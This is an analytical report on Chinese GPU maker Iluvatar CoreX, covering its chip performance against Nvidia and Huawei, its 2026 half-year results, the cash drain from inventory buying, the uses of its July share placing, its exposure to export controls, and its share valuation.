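According to Lin in *Iluvatar CoreX lays out GPU roadmap to surpass Nvidia by 2027*, the company said it had already met the first target. Its main evidence was a claim that its chip ran DeepSeek V3 about 20% more efficiently than Hopper. Hopper is a family of chips that includes the powerful H100 and H200 as well as the H20, a weaker version that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls. A 20% lead over an H20 would mean much less than one over an H200, and Caixin Global's summary of the claim does not identify the Hopper chip used in the comparison.

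The claim is also surprising given the earlier Tiangai figures. The H100's 16-bit speed is 989 TFLOPS, more than five times that of the Tiangai-150. Iluvatar could have closed the gap by greatly improving its hardware, or it could have chosen a test that depends more on bandwidth and software than on arithmetic, such as running DeepSeek V3 for a small number of users. The claim could be true for that task and still be little evidence of how well the chip handles training.

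Later targets are even harder to judge, because "better" could refer to speed, energy use or cost. The company did not link TG Gen 4 to a named architecture when it described the chip in August, so the July release does not show whether the company is keeping to its schedule. Wccftech's *A Chinese AI Chip Startup Unveils a Roadmap* (2026) noted that the report of the plan gave little explanation of how the company would catch up. After the half-year results, the graphics analyst Peddie wrote in *Iluvatar CoreX turns demand into profit* (2026) that the plan now depended on how well the company handled software, manufacturing and deployment.

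### How the chips compare with those of rivals

The table below compares the available figures. The last column applies the bandwidth rule to Qwen3-8B at 16 bits with one user. A dash marks a figure missing from the table, which the maker may still have disclosed.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Arithmetic speed (TFLOPS) | Limit on Qwen3-8B (tokens per second) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
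| Iluvatar CoreX TG Gen 1 | 32 | 1,200 | 147 at 16 bits | 75 |
| Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai-150 | – | – | 190 at 16 bits | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX TG Gen 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 | 2,039 | 312 at 16 bits | 127 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3,350 | 989 at 16 bits | 209 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 | 4,800 | 989 at 16 bits | 300 |
| Nvidia B100 (Blackwell) | 192 | 8,000 | 1,750 at 16 bits | 500 |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU (Blackwell) | 192 | – | 2,250 at 16 bits | – |
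| Nvidia Rubin CPX | 128 | – | 30,000 at 4 bits | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 | 3,200 | 600 at 16 bits | 200 |
| Huawei Atlas 350 | 112 | – | 1,560 at 4 bits | – |
| Alibaba Zhenwu M890 | 144 | – | – | – |

The H200 figures come from Nvidia. Its advertised 16-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOPS is halved here because it assumes sparsity. The GB200 and Ascend 910C speeds are the system totals in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) divided by the number of chips. The paper used those totals as inputs to a simulation and did not measure them. Speeds at 4 bits and 16 bits are not directly comparable, because the same chip can usually do several times as many calculations per second on 4-bit numbers.

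Huawei compensates for slower chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system has 5.3 times as many processors as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 and, by the paper's figures, 1.4 times the total speed. Using more chips takes more equipment and makes the links between them more important.

Other Chinese companies have done the same. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Huawei showed a system that links 1,024 of its newer Ascend 950 cards, as Yang Jie (2026) reported in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. The system totals 2 million TFLOPS at 4 bits, or almost 2,000 per card. The Atlas 350, which uses the Ascend 950PR, reaches 1,560, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026). Huawei advertised that card as 2.87 times as fast as Nvidia's H20, but the H20 cannot process 4-bit numbers natively, so the two chips were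 not doing the same calculations.

Alibaba exhibited a system built around its Zhenwu M890, whose links carry 800 GB per second between chips, according to Leikeji (2026). Moore Threads, another Chinese GPU designer, said its Huagang architecture could scale to clusters of 100,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads unveils new Huagang GPU architecture at MUSA developer conference* (2025). Iluvatar CoreX was still increasing its investment in research on such rack-sized systems in August. It appears to be behind Huawei in this area, and perhaps behind smaller rivals such as MetaX, which also showed a system at the conference.

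### What have outsiders measured?

Independent tests could show whether TG Gen 4 makes up for these gaps. An obvious source is InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which measures how fast chips run large models. In August 2026, the subjects listed on its articles page included Huawei, Nvidia and AMD but not Iluvatar CoreX, according to SemiAnalysis (2026).

Some research on Chinese chips withholds the makers' names. *H2* (2025) describes training a language model on more than 1,000 chips of different kinds, and compares four unnamed types with Nvidia's A100. One of the four could be a TG chip, but readers cannot tell.

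Researchers have published more about Huawei, including its weaknesses. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes tests of two mixture-of-experts models, one for text and one that also handles images, on a single machine with 16 Ascend devices. The researchers found several software defects, and the system worked best at a certain number of simultaneous requests. They cautioned that they had chosen demanding models, that their speed measurements were rough and that later software would probably fix some of the problems. They still expected the same underlying kinds of problem to affect other non-GPU chips.

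Iluvatar CoreX may avoid some of these difficulties because its design resembles Nvidia's, but it has only about 650 research and development staff to find and fix faults across its chips and software.

Iluvatar CoreX had more than 290 customers in June 2025, more than 340 at the end of that year and more than 380 by June 2026. Those customers have been able to test the chips themselves, so the growth suggests the chips are good enough for many practical jobs. It is weaker evidence that they match Nvidia's, because Chinese buyers cannot freely choose Nvidia's best chips.

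## Why did it need more cash six months after its IPO?

Iluvatar CoreX was paying for parts and inventory much faster than its customers were paying for chips. In the first half of 2026 its operations used RMB2,785.6 million in cash, about nine-tenths of the net proceeds of its January IPO. The company reported a profit for the same six months, but it came from a rise in the price of another company's shares.

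### Growth and losses since 2022

Iluvatar CoreX lost RMB3.27 billion from 2022 through 2025, on total revenue of RMB2.05 billion. Annual revenue rose more than fivefold between 2022 and 2025, while the annual loss grew by about 80%. The table gives figures from the company's annual report, followed by the half-year results, in millions of renminbi. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold.

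| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 189.4 | 289.0 | 539.5 | 1,033.6 | 324.3 | 945.7 |
| Gross margin | 59.4% | 49.5% | 49.1% | 54.0% | 50.1% | 17.2% |
| Profit or loss | −553.6 | −817.4 | −892.4 | −1,003.7 | −609.3 | 106.3 |
| Adjusted profit or loss | −432.8 | −609.7 | −644.7 | −437.7 | −299.8 | 246.0 |

Research, the company's largest cost, came to RMB974.2 million in 2025, far more than its gross profit of RMB558.0 million. A chip designer pays for a design before it sells any chips, and the design costs the same however many it sells. Heavy early losses are therefore normal, and higher sales should eventually cover them.

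This seemed to be starting to happen in 2025, when the adjusted loss shrank by 32.1%. The adjusted loss leaves out listing costs and share-based payments (the accounting cost of giving shares to staff, which uses no cash).

Before it listed, Iluvatar CoreX was already spending much more cash than it was losing. Its operating cash outflow rose from RMB618.0 million in 2024, slightly less than its adjusted loss, to RMB1,161.6 million in 2025, 2.7 times its adjusted loss. Inventory more than doubled during 2025, from RMB343 million to RMB710 million (Lee, 2026, *700 million yuan paper profit underpins turnaround*).

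### Sales in the first half of 2026

Revenue for the half rose 191.6% from a year earlier. Inference chips brought in RMB654.2 million, more than seven times the year-earlier figure, and revenue from training chips rose 38.0% to RMB261.9 million. Sales of complete servers and clusters fell 68.1% to RMB13.6 million, which Iluvatar CoreX attributed mainly to its decision to concentrate on chips.

Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 33% higher than in the second half of 2025, when it was RMB709.3 million (the full-year figure minus the first half). Inference revenue rose by 160% between the two periods, but training revenue fell by a third, from RMB394.0 million. Some buyers may have been waiting for TG Gen 4, which came out in July. The 2025 figure also included sales from a push to clear stocks of TG Gen 1, the chip from 2021.

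The company depends heavily on a few buyers. Its five largest customers accounted for 43.0% of revenue in 2025, and the largest for 16.1%, or about RMB166 million. The company listed this dependence among its main risks. The figure of more than 380 customers in June 2026 seems to include everyone it has ever served, so it does not show how many were still buying.

One more large customer could change the figures considerably. According to Lee, Reuters reported in June that the company was in talks with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A deal could involve at least 50,000 chips in 2026, mostly to run ByteDance's Doubao AI model. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the company did not mention a deal in its half-year results.

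### A profit from someone else's shares

Iluvatar CoreX's reported profit of RMB106.3 million included RMB760.2 million of fair-value gains, which are increases in the market value of investments it still holds. Without them, the company would have lost about RMB654 million, compared with a loss of RMB609.3 million a year earlier.

Almost all of the gain came from SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company that processes wafers and packages chips. Iluvatar CoreX bought 5,081,300 of its shares for RMB100.0 million, or RMB19.68 each, when SJ listed in Shanghai in April 2026. By 30 June they were worth RMB168.44 each. Accounting rules required Iluvatar CoreX to record the RMB755.9 million increase as income, although it had sold none of the shares.

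Iluvatar CoreX bought its SJ shares as a strategic investor and has to hold them for 12 months, according to 金融界's *天数智芯靠炒股浮盈扭亏，主业仍不赚钱* (2026). It therefore could not sell them to pay for wafers or memory in 2026, and their value could fall before it is free to sell. The core business still makes no money, according to the article's headline, and Iluvatar CoreX would have reported a loss if SJ's share price had been 12.5% lower on 30 June.

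Two weeks before the results, Iluvatar CoreX's *Positive Profit Alert* (2026) attributed the change from loss to profit primarily to these gains. Lee used the alert's ranges to estimate a loss of RMB590 million to RMB730 million without the gains, and the final figure was near the middle of that range. Peddie nevertheless wrote in a headline that the company had turned demand into profit.

Removing only the gain may overstate the underlying loss, because the company also had foreign-exchange losses of RMB96.0 million that were unrelated to how well its chips sold. Excluding both, the loss would be about RMB558 million. Subtracting selling, administrative and research costs from the gross profit of RMB162.6 million instead gives a loss of RMB636.9 million.

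The investment gain also inflates the company's adjusted profit of RMB246.0 million, which excludes share-based payments and listing costs. Without the gain, the adjusted result is a loss of RMB514.2 million, 72% larger than the adjusted loss a year earlier. The unadjusted loss, also excluding the gain, grew only about 7% because share-based payments fell from RMB295.9 million to RMB134.4 million.

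The results look better without two unusual costs in the half, a loss on server components and a write-down of stock, which together came to RMB243.3 million. Excluding those costs and exchange losses reduces the adjusted loss to about RMB175 million, compared with about RMB295 million on the same basis a year earlier. The chip business was therefore improving, provided the unusual costs do not return.

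Rivals' results need similar care. Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026) reported these figures for three of them and for Iluvatar CoreX, in millions of renminbi:

| | Revenue | Profit or loss | Research spending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iluvatar CoreX | 946 | 106 | 559 |
| Biren | about 1,200 | −377 | 804 |
| MetaX | about 1,300 | 612 | 525 |
| Moore Threads | about 1,700 | −11.6 | 769 |

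Iluvatar CoreX had the lowest revenue of the four. Without the SJ gain, it would also have had the largest loss, though the others' figures may include one-off items too. MetaX's profit and research spending together came to almost 90% of its revenue, which chip sales alone are unlikely to explain. Yicai Global compared Iluvatar CoreX's profit with a loss of RMB300 million a year earlier, but that was the adjusted loss, so the comparison mixes two measures.

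### Why the gross margin collapsed

Revenue almost tripled in the first half, but gross profit barely moved, from RMB162.4 million to RMB162.6 million. The gross margin fell by 32.9 percentage points, from 50.1% to 17.2%. Working from the company's figures for each product, the fall divides roughly as follows:

| Cause | Change in gross margin (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| More inference chips in the mix, and smaller changes | −6.5 |
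| Server components sold below cost | −18.8 |
| Write-down of stock | −7.6 |

The combined margin on chips fell from 50.3% to 43.9% in a year, even though both chip lines became more profitable. The margin on training chips rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, and that on inference chips from 32.4% to 35.6%. But inference chips, which have much lower margins, went from 31% of chip revenue to 71%. With the old mix, the combined margin would have risen to about 55%.

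Margins on both lines look weaker compared with the second half of 2025, when they were about 67% for training chips and 42% for inference chips, calculated by subtracting first-half figures from full-year figures. Iluvatar CoreX credited the year-on-year improvement in inference margins to higher selling prices for better products, but that does not explain why those margins fell by about six points from the previous half.

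Iluvatar CoreX wrote down its part-finished products by RMB72.2 million. A company writes down inventory when it expects to sell it for less than it cost. Iluvatar CoreX attributed the write-down to a "new market and product strategy" but didn't name the products.

The company sold server components for RMB14.8 million at a gross loss of RMB171.0 million, so it recovered about 8% of the RMB185.8 million they had cost. The loss was larger than the whole company's gross profit for the half.

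The company said it had bought the parts as reserves and later sold them to some customers who needed them. It accepted the loss to support long-term relationships and future business with those customers.

Wanting to help customers explains why the company might give a discount, but hardly one of 92%. The company did not name the customers or the parts, or say how much business it expected in return. It said in July that some components, including memory, were in short supply, and scarce parts should have been easy to sell for close to their cost. If the parts were obsolete, they had lost most of their value before any customer asked for them, so the wish to help customers explains little of the loss.

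The buyers may also have received the components cheaply in return for ordering chips at full price. The component loss would then be a discount on the chips, and subtracting all of it from chip profits would cut the chip margin from 43.9% to about 25%. The published figures only weakly support this. Revenue from Hong Kong was RMB14.8 million, the same as component revenue, so the components apparently went to buyers there, while all other revenue came from the mainland. A mainland group could have bought the components through a Hong Kong subsidiary, but the company has not said so.

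### Where RMB2.8 billion went

Iluvatar CoreX's operations used RMB2,785.6 million in cash, far more than its loss of RMB654 million. Most of the difference was in working capital, the money tied up between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. When the company buys a memory chip, it pays at once, but the purchase only counts as a cost in the profit figures when the company sells the finished product or writes it down.

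The calculation below starts from reported profit, removes the investment gain and share-based payments, and adds the balance sheet changes between 31 December and 30 June. Amounts are in millions of renminbi.

| Item | Effect on cash |
|---|---:|
| Reported profit | +106.3 |
| Fair-value gains, which brought in no cash | −760.2 |
| Share-based payments, which used no cash | +134.4 |
| Increase in inventories | −1,258.3 |
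| Increase in trade and bills receivables | −661.1 |
| Increase in prepayments and other receivables | −1,312.2 |
| Increase in trade payables | +796.0 |
| Everything else | +169.5 |
| Operating cash flow | −2,785.6 |

The line for everything else, which covers items such as depreciation and exchange losses, is the amount needed to reach the company's total. The balance-sheet changes are also approximate, because some receivables may relate to investments rather than operations.

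Inventories rose from RMB709.8 million to RMB1,968.1 million. The goods sold in the first half had cost the company about RMB525 million, excluding component sales and the write-down. At that pace, the inventory would last about 22 months, compared with about 14 months at the end of 2025, based on the pace of the preceding half.

Prepayments and other receivables tripled to RMB1,942.3 million. The company did not break the figure down, but much of it was presumably money paid to suppliers for goods that had not yet arrived.

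Trade and bills receivables, the money customers owed for past sales, reached RMB1,237.7 million, 31% more than revenue for the entire half. Receivables include value-added tax, which revenue excludes, but the tax is too small to explain the gap. At the end of 2025, receivables had equalled only 81% of the previous half's revenue. Either customers were taking longer to pay or the company made many of its sales shortly before the end of June. Nearly all the invoices were less than a year old, so few were long overdue.

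Suppliers provided some of the money by extending credit. Trade payables, or unpaid bills to suppliers, rose from RMB31.1 million to RMB827.2 million. Such bills are normally due within 30 to 60 days, so most would have fallen due in July and August.

Changes in inventories, receivables, prepayments and payables used RMB2,435.5 million, or 87% of the operating cash outflow. Without them, operations would have used about RMB350 million in six months. The proceeds of the January IPO could have covered outflows of that size for several years, so the company needed more cash so soon because its inventories and receivables had grown.

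### How much cash was left?

Iluvatar CoreX held RMB2,910.8 million in cash on 30 June, almost twice as much as at the end of 2025. But its borrowings had grown even more, from RMB1,009.0 million to RMB2,687.0 million. Cash exceeded borrowings by only RMB223.8 million, down from RMB495.7 million in December, even though the company had completed its IPO in between.

The company also needed much of its cash soon. After paying suppliers' bills and the RMB1,285.2 million of borrowings due within a year, it would have had RMB798.4 million left, plus RMB182.3 million in deposits maturing within the year. Together, these would have covered about two months of spending at the first half's rate. Banks often renew such loans, so the company was not necessarily close to running out of money, but it could not have kept buying at that rate for long without new funds.

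The placing raised HK$7,033.5 million after costs, or about RMB6,049 million at RMB0.86 to the Hong Kong dollar, the rate implied by Lee's currency conversions. That was more than the company's net assets of RMB5,799.8 million on 30 June. It would cover about 13 months of operating cash outflow at the first half's rate, or about 19 months with the cash already in the bank, before any loan repayments.

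More borrowing would have been cheap, since the company was paying fixed rates of 1.53% to 2.55% on RMB988.5 million of its loans. But a loan the size of the placing would have more than tripled its borrowings. Because its operations weren't generating cash, the company would have had to repay the loan by selling inventory, borrowing again or issuing shares later. New shares never have to be repaid, so they were a safer way to finance goods that may take a year or two to sell.

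Investors who bought in July had to decide without the half-year accounts, which came out on 28 August, just over seven weeks after the company signed the placing agreement. The latest published balance sheet at the time was from December 2025.

### Stocking up for growth, or growth that consumes cash?

A company that expects much higher sales has to buy parts in advance, particularly when some are scarce. On this reading, the outflow is temporary, because the company will turn the inventory into chips and sell them at a profit. The growth in inference sales and the reported talks with ByteDance support this view. If the company sold all of its June inventory at the first half's chip margin, it would bring in about RMB3.5 billion, more than three times its 2025 revenue, not counting any goods it had prepaid for.

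The less favourable reading is that each increase in sales will require a larger advance payment. Inference chips, which produced all the growth since the second half of 2025, leave less than 36% of their price to cover research and other costs. Customers also seem to be paying more slowly. A company can keep growing this way for years, but only while lenders and shareholders fund it.

Contract liabilities, which are mainly payments that customers make before delivery, fell from RMB126.9 million to RMB54.2 million. If customers had placed firm orders for the growing inventory, some would probably have paid deposits and the figure would have risen. But large internet companies can often avoid paying in advance, so the fall does not rule out big orders.

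Inventory purchases better explain why the company needed cash in July, since they account for most of the outflow. Whether they were a good use of money depends on sales that had not yet happened. Computer chips lose value quickly when better ones appear, and the company had already written down part-finished products and sold spare components for a fraction of their cost. Writing down 10% of the inventory it held in June would cost it RMB197 million, more than its gross profit for the whole half.

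## What was the money meant to buy?

Iluvatar CoreX planned to spend most of the placing money on parts. It set aside about 60% of the net proceeds, roughly HK$4.22 billion, to buy critical materials and components and make its supply chain more resilient, according to Lee. That left about HK$2.81 billion for everything else. Kirkland & Ellis listed the uses in this order:

1. supply-chain resilience and strategic procurement
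2. faster product updates and research on next-generation products
3. software, and AI computing solutions for key industries
4. selective investments and acquisitions
5. working capital and general corporate purposes

The company said it had to buy early and build up stocks because demand for training and inference clusters was growing while some components, such as memory, were scarce. Press reports that gave research as the purpose of the sale mentioned only the second item on the list. Before the launch, Dina had written, more accurately, that the money would pay for research, factory space and inventory. But Iluvatar CoreX has no chip plant, and at the end of June it had committed only RMB96.5 million to future purchases of property, equipment and intangible assets, so "factory space" makes sense only as capacity at other companies' plants.

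### How the plan changed after January

The company planned to spend about 80% of the money from its earlier IPO on researching and developing products and solutions, 10% on sales and marketing, and 10% on working capital and general purposes, Finet (2025) reported. The table applies those percentages to the amount the IPO actually raised after costs.

| Use | January IPO (HK$ million) | July placing (HK$ million) |
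|---|---:|---:|
| Supply chain and procurement | no separate amount | about 4,220 |
| Research and development | about 2,807 | part of 2,813 |
| Sales and marketing | about 351 | not listed |
| Investments and acquisitions | not listed | part of 2,813 |
| Working capital and general purposes | about 351 | part of 2,813 |
| Total after costs | 3,509 | 7,034 |

Even if the company spent all of the remaining 40% on research, the placing would add only about as much research money as the IPO did. The placing was twice the size of the IPO because of the money meant for parts.

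The IPO plan also helps explain why the company could not simply buy parts with the cash it already had. Even if it had paid for all its first-half research out of IPO money, about RMB1.9 billion of the IPO money set aside for research would still have been unspent at the end of June, equal to roughly 60% of its cash and deposits. Hong Kong-listed companies have to disclose changes in how they use IPO money, so Iluvatar CoreX could not spend it on memory chips without disclosing the change.

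Iluvatar CoreX seems to have bought much of its inventory with loans. In the first half, inventories and prepayments grew by about RMB1.8 billion, after subtracting the extra credit from suppliers, and borrowings grew by about RMB1.7 billion. The similar amounts may be a coincidence, but they suggest that the share sale replaced bank loans as the way to pay for parts.

### How many chips would HK$4.22 billion cover?

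At RMB0.86 to the Hong Kong dollar, the procurement money comes to about RMB3.63 billion. The chips Iluvatar CoreX sold in the first half of 2026 cost it RMB514 million, so the money would buy about seven times as many at the same cost per chip. Selling them at the first half's margin would bring in about RMB6.5 billion, more than six times the company's 2025 revenue.

The order reportedly under discussion with ByteDance is too small to account for a budget that large. In the first half of 2025 the company shipped 6,200 training chips and 9,500 inference chips, according to Caixin. Dividing the cost of sales for each type by the number shipped gives about RMB12,700 per training chip and RMB6,200 per inference chip. At that cost, 50,000 inference chips would take RMB310 million, or 9% of the procurement money. The newer inference chips probably cost more to make, but even at four times the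 cost, the order would use only about a third of the procurement money.

Some of the money probably paid for goods that had already arrived, since most of the company's unpaid supplier bills fell due in July and August. Higher memory prices would use up more. "Resilience" may also include deposits to reserve capacity, or the cost of adapting a design so a second factory can make it. Still, the size of the budget implies that the company expected several large customers, or feared that some parts would later be unavailable at any price.

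### What a chip designer has to secure

Iluvatar CoreX depends on other firms for foundry capacity, fast memory, packaging and design software. US export controls and money affect each of these differently.

**Foundry capacity** is the hardest to buy. Shortly before the IPO, Chen explained in *Iluvvatar makes GPU microchops* that US sanctions in late 2024 had effectively cut Chinese AI chip companies off from TSMC. Many turned to mainland foundries, mainly SMIC, the largest. But the US also restricts the machines SMIC can buy, which has held it to a process of about 7 nanometres (nm) while TSMC has moved on to 2 nm. A more advanced process fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power per calculation.

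Iluvatar CoreX's GPGPUs use 7 nm manufacturing, according to Cheng, so SMIC should be technically able to make chips like them. Getting enough of them is harder, because SMIC has little 7 nm capacity and cannot freely buy the equipment to add more. Chen wrote that the available slots typically go to bigger customers such as Huawei.

Older designs have a better chance of being made abroad than new ones. Under a US rule from January 2025, foundries must presume that an advanced processor for a Chinese designer is a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome this presumption is to have an approved packaging firm certify that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. TG Gen 1, with 24 billion, would pass that test, though it would also have to stay within separate performance limits. A chip that could compete with Nvidia's recent products almost certainly would not pass, since even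 the A100 from 2020 has 54 billion.

Iluvatar CoreX can use the cash to make a foundry a better offer, such as a deposit or a higher price per wafer, but this does not give the foundry more machines. Biren also raised HK$7 billion that July, and if Chinese designers all use their new money to bid for the same 7 nm wafers, much of it will go toward higher wafer prices rather than more chips. Iluvatar CoreX could still gain by outbidding smaller firms, but it seems unlikely to outbid Huawei.

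**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor, so data can move between the memory and the processor very quickly. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In December 2024 the US restricted sales to China of essentially every type of HBM then in production. The rule also applied to the Korean companies because they use American technology. The main Chinese alternative is the memory maker CXMT, which started on HBM years after the other three.

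The company's complaint about scarce memory could refer to HBM or to the ordinary memory used in servers and cheaper cards. Ordinary memory is scarce mainly because of demand from AI data centres worldwide, so a buyer with HK$4 billion can order early and pay more. But the same buyer can get only as much HBM as a Chinese maker can produce or a foreign one is licensed to sell.

**Advanced packaging** joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. TSMC also leads in this, but China has several packaging firms, so Iluvatar CoreX has more choice than it does with foundries.

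Iluvatar has already had to change suppliers once, after its chip packaging was disrupted from November 2024 to February 2025, according to Caixin's *Chinese GPU Maker Iluvatar CoreX Climbs in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Caixin's dates come from AI-generated timelines that give no cause for the disruption. But TSMC stopped supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in November 2024, on American orders, so the two events were probably connected.

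The damage looks limited. Revenue in the first half of 2025 was 64% higher than a year earlier, and the company's annual report said no shortage had materially harmed it in 2025, though the disruption lasted into February. A small designer replaced a packaging supplier in about three months, but replacing a foundry usually takes much longer because engineers have to rework the design for the new foundry's process.

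Iluvatar CoreX also has financial ties to two Chinese packaging firms. Finet noted that Tongfu Microelectronics was a cornerstone investor in Iluvatar CoreX's IPO, and Iluvatar CoreX owns shares in SJ Semiconductor, the investment behind its first-half profit. It said it bought the SJ shares because it was optimistic about advanced packaging and hoped for a good return, and it did not claim that they came with reserved capacity. A 0.27% stake would not normally give a customer much influence, but such ties might help when a supplier decides which customers to serve first.

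**Design software** lets engineers lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuit will work before anyone makes it. The three dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. In late May 2025 the US government told them to stop supplying China without a licence, then lifted the order in early July. Iluvatar CoreX did not know during those weeks whether it would keep its access, and decided to prioritise non-American vendors, according to Caixin.

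The company can pay to switch to Chinese design software, though switching would take time. It can license the software and pay engineers to learn it, but the foundry must also provide files that describe its manufacturing process in a form the software can use. Since 2022 the US has restricted another kind of design software, for a transistor type found mostly in chips of 3 nm and below, but this makes little difference to the company because it can't get such chips made.

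A further risk, being added to the US government's Entity List, would affect all four at once. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to organisations on the list. Two of Iluvatar CoreX's rivals, Biren and Moore Threads, were added in October 2023, but Iluvatar CoreX was not added then. Large stocks of parts would keep a company newly added to the list going for a while, which is a decent argument for buying early, but they would not help it make the next generation of chips.

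These limits explain why the company might want far more inventory than its sales seem to justify. It lost its packaging supplier one winter and nearly lost its design software the next summer. It therefore has much more reason to hold two years' worth of parts than a designer that can reorder at any time, even if some of the stock loses value in storage.

### What does the research money pay for?

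Iluvatar CoreX spent RMB558.9 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, 23.8% more than a year earlier. The company attributed the increase to materials, tape-outs and a larger research team. As a share of revenue, research spending fell from 94% in 2025 to 59%, because sales grew much faster.

Engineers' pay is probably the largest expense. The company had 916 full-time employees at the end of June, up from 685 a year before, and more than 650 of them worked in research and development. Total staff costs were RMB357 million for the half, excluding share awards. If research staff earned the company average, their pay came to about RMB250 million, a little under half of research spending.

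The company also licenses ready-made blocks of circuitry, such as the part that connects a chip to its memory, because designing every block itself would take too long. Its government grants help pay for these licences.

Tape-out is when a chip company sends a finished design to the foundry for its first production run. The foundry makes a set of masks, which are plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. For a 7 nm design, the masks cost millions of dollars. If the first chips have a serious fault, the company must correct the design, pay for at least some new masks and wait months for another batch. Iluvatar CoreX is developing training, inference and edge chips at the same time, so it has to pay for several tape-outs.

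At the first half's rate, research costs about RMB1.12 billion a year. The remaining 40% of the placing money, about RMB2.42 billion, would cover almost 2.2 years of research if all of it were spent on that. Half of it would last just over a year. Research costs are also rising, and with growth of 23.8% a year, even the full 40% would last only about 20 months.

If IPO money paid for the first half's research, the unspent remainder would cover another 1.7 years at the same rate. The company could therefore pay for its research until at least early 2028 without the placing, unless costs rose sharply or it spent the IPO money on something else, so it did not urgently need to sell shares in July 2026 for that purpose.

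More research money can produce better designs and software and get more out of a 7 nm chip, but it cannot turn a 7 nm process into a 3 nm one. Each new generation of Iluvatar CoreX's chips will therefore probably bring smaller gains in speed and power efficiency than Nvidia's.

### Solutions, acquisitions and working capital

The third use on the list was software and industry solutions, even though the company's sales of complete servers and clusters were shrinking. Iluvatar CoreX attributed the drop to its decision to concentrate on chips, but elsewhere in its half-year results it also blamed the coordination of supplies and changes to delivery schedules. It would be odd for the company to want to expand solutions in July if it was turning away from them. If the second explanation is the main one, the company may have lacked the parts to build complete systems, and the procurement money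 would help this business too.

Spending on software makes more sense, because Iluvatar CoreX has to persuade customers to leave Nvidia's platform and no US rule stops it from hiring programmers.

The company named no acquisition target. At the end of June it had no plans for major investments beyond those in its IPO prospectus, so this item seems meant to let it act if an opportunity comes up. It could buy small stakes in suppliers, like the one in SJ, or buy a design team, which might be quicker than hiring engineers one by one.

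Working capital overlaps with the first use, because parts held in a warehouse are working capital. More than 60% of the placing money therefore goes into running the business.

### Will government policy bring in buyers?

Inventory is useful only if customers want the chips, and both the Chinese and US governments have been pushing customers towards Chinese suppliers. Dina wrote that Beijing had pressed the country's leading technology companies to buy domestic chips wherever they could. Lee cited a Reuters report that Chinese chipmakers supplied nearly 41% of the market for AI servers in 2025.

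Iluvatar CoreX also receives money directly from the state. It recorded RMB65.4 million of government grants as income in the first half of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. The grants equaled about 12% of its research costs but were small compared with what it raised from investors.

The company's IPO prospectus cited a forecast that China's AI chip market would grow from RMB217.5 billion in 2024 to RMB898.1 billion in 2029, and that the share of domestic GPGPUs would rise from 17.4% to more than 50%, as Chen reported. On those figures, sales of domestic GPGPUs would grow about twelvefold. If Iluvatar CoreX grew at the same rate, its revenue would reach about RMB6.4 billion in 2029. That is almost exactly what it could earn from the parts the placing was meant to buy, but it would need to sell the chips well before then, while they are still competitive. Companies usually pay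 for the market forecasts in their prospectuses, so this one is more likely to be too high than too low.

The US controls that keep Iluvatar CoreX from having its chips made at TSMC also keep Nvidia's best chips from its customers, many of whom would probably buy Nvidia if they could. Looser US policy on chip sales could therefore hurt the company, especially if it came while the company held a large stock of unsold chips.

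In November 2026 the US limited remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing the hardware. Customers who lose that option will need more chips in China. But much of the rented capacity was attractive for training large models, and Iluvatar CoreX's recent growth has come from inference. Huawei, which already sells very large training systems, seems better placed to win those customers first.

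Iluvatar CoreX might still benefit if Huawei cannot fill all its orders. But both companies need advanced chips from Chinese foundries, so whatever prevents Huawei from meeting demand may also hold back Iluvatar CoreX. The parts Iluvatar CoreX bought early would then be worth much more, provided they include processors and not just memory.

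## Was HK$476 a fair price, judged then and since?

The buyers paid HK$476 for shares that had closed at HK$560 the day before, so they got a bargain by the market price at the time. But that price valued the company at more than 100 times its 2025 revenue. By late November the buyers had lost about two-thirds of their money.

### How the shares reached HK$560

Much of the rise from the IPO price of HK$144.60 came on four days in spring. The shares jumped more than 35% on 8 April, more than 17% on both 13 and 16 April, and more than 14% on 6 May, according to headlines listed with 每日经济新闻's *港股天数智芯午后涨超8%* (2026). If those gains lasted until the close, together they doubled the price.

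The shares peaked at HK$887.50, according to Now Finance's share-quote page, *09903 天數智芯 個股報價*. The peak almost certainly came before the placing, because the shares averaged only HK$483.71 over the 50 trading days to 7 September. The July buyers therefore paid about 46% less than that year's highest price.

Dina credited the rally to US export controls, which had given Chinese chipmakers a captive market. In June, Reuters reported talks with ByteDance over at least 50,000 chips. ByteDance could become a large customer, but the report came too late to explain the jumps in April.

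The company's sales grew quickly, but its share price rose much faster. At the IPO price, the company was worth about HK$36.8 billion, or 31 times its 2025 revenue. By July, that multiple had more than tripled.

### What a buyer at HK$476 was paying for

The price of HK$476 valued the company at HK$128.1 billion, or about RMB110 billion, based on the 269.2 million shares in issue after the placing. That was 107 times its 2025 revenue of RMB1.034 billion. The multiple falls to 58 if annual revenue is estimated by doubling the first-half 2026 figure, which nobody outside the company knew in July.

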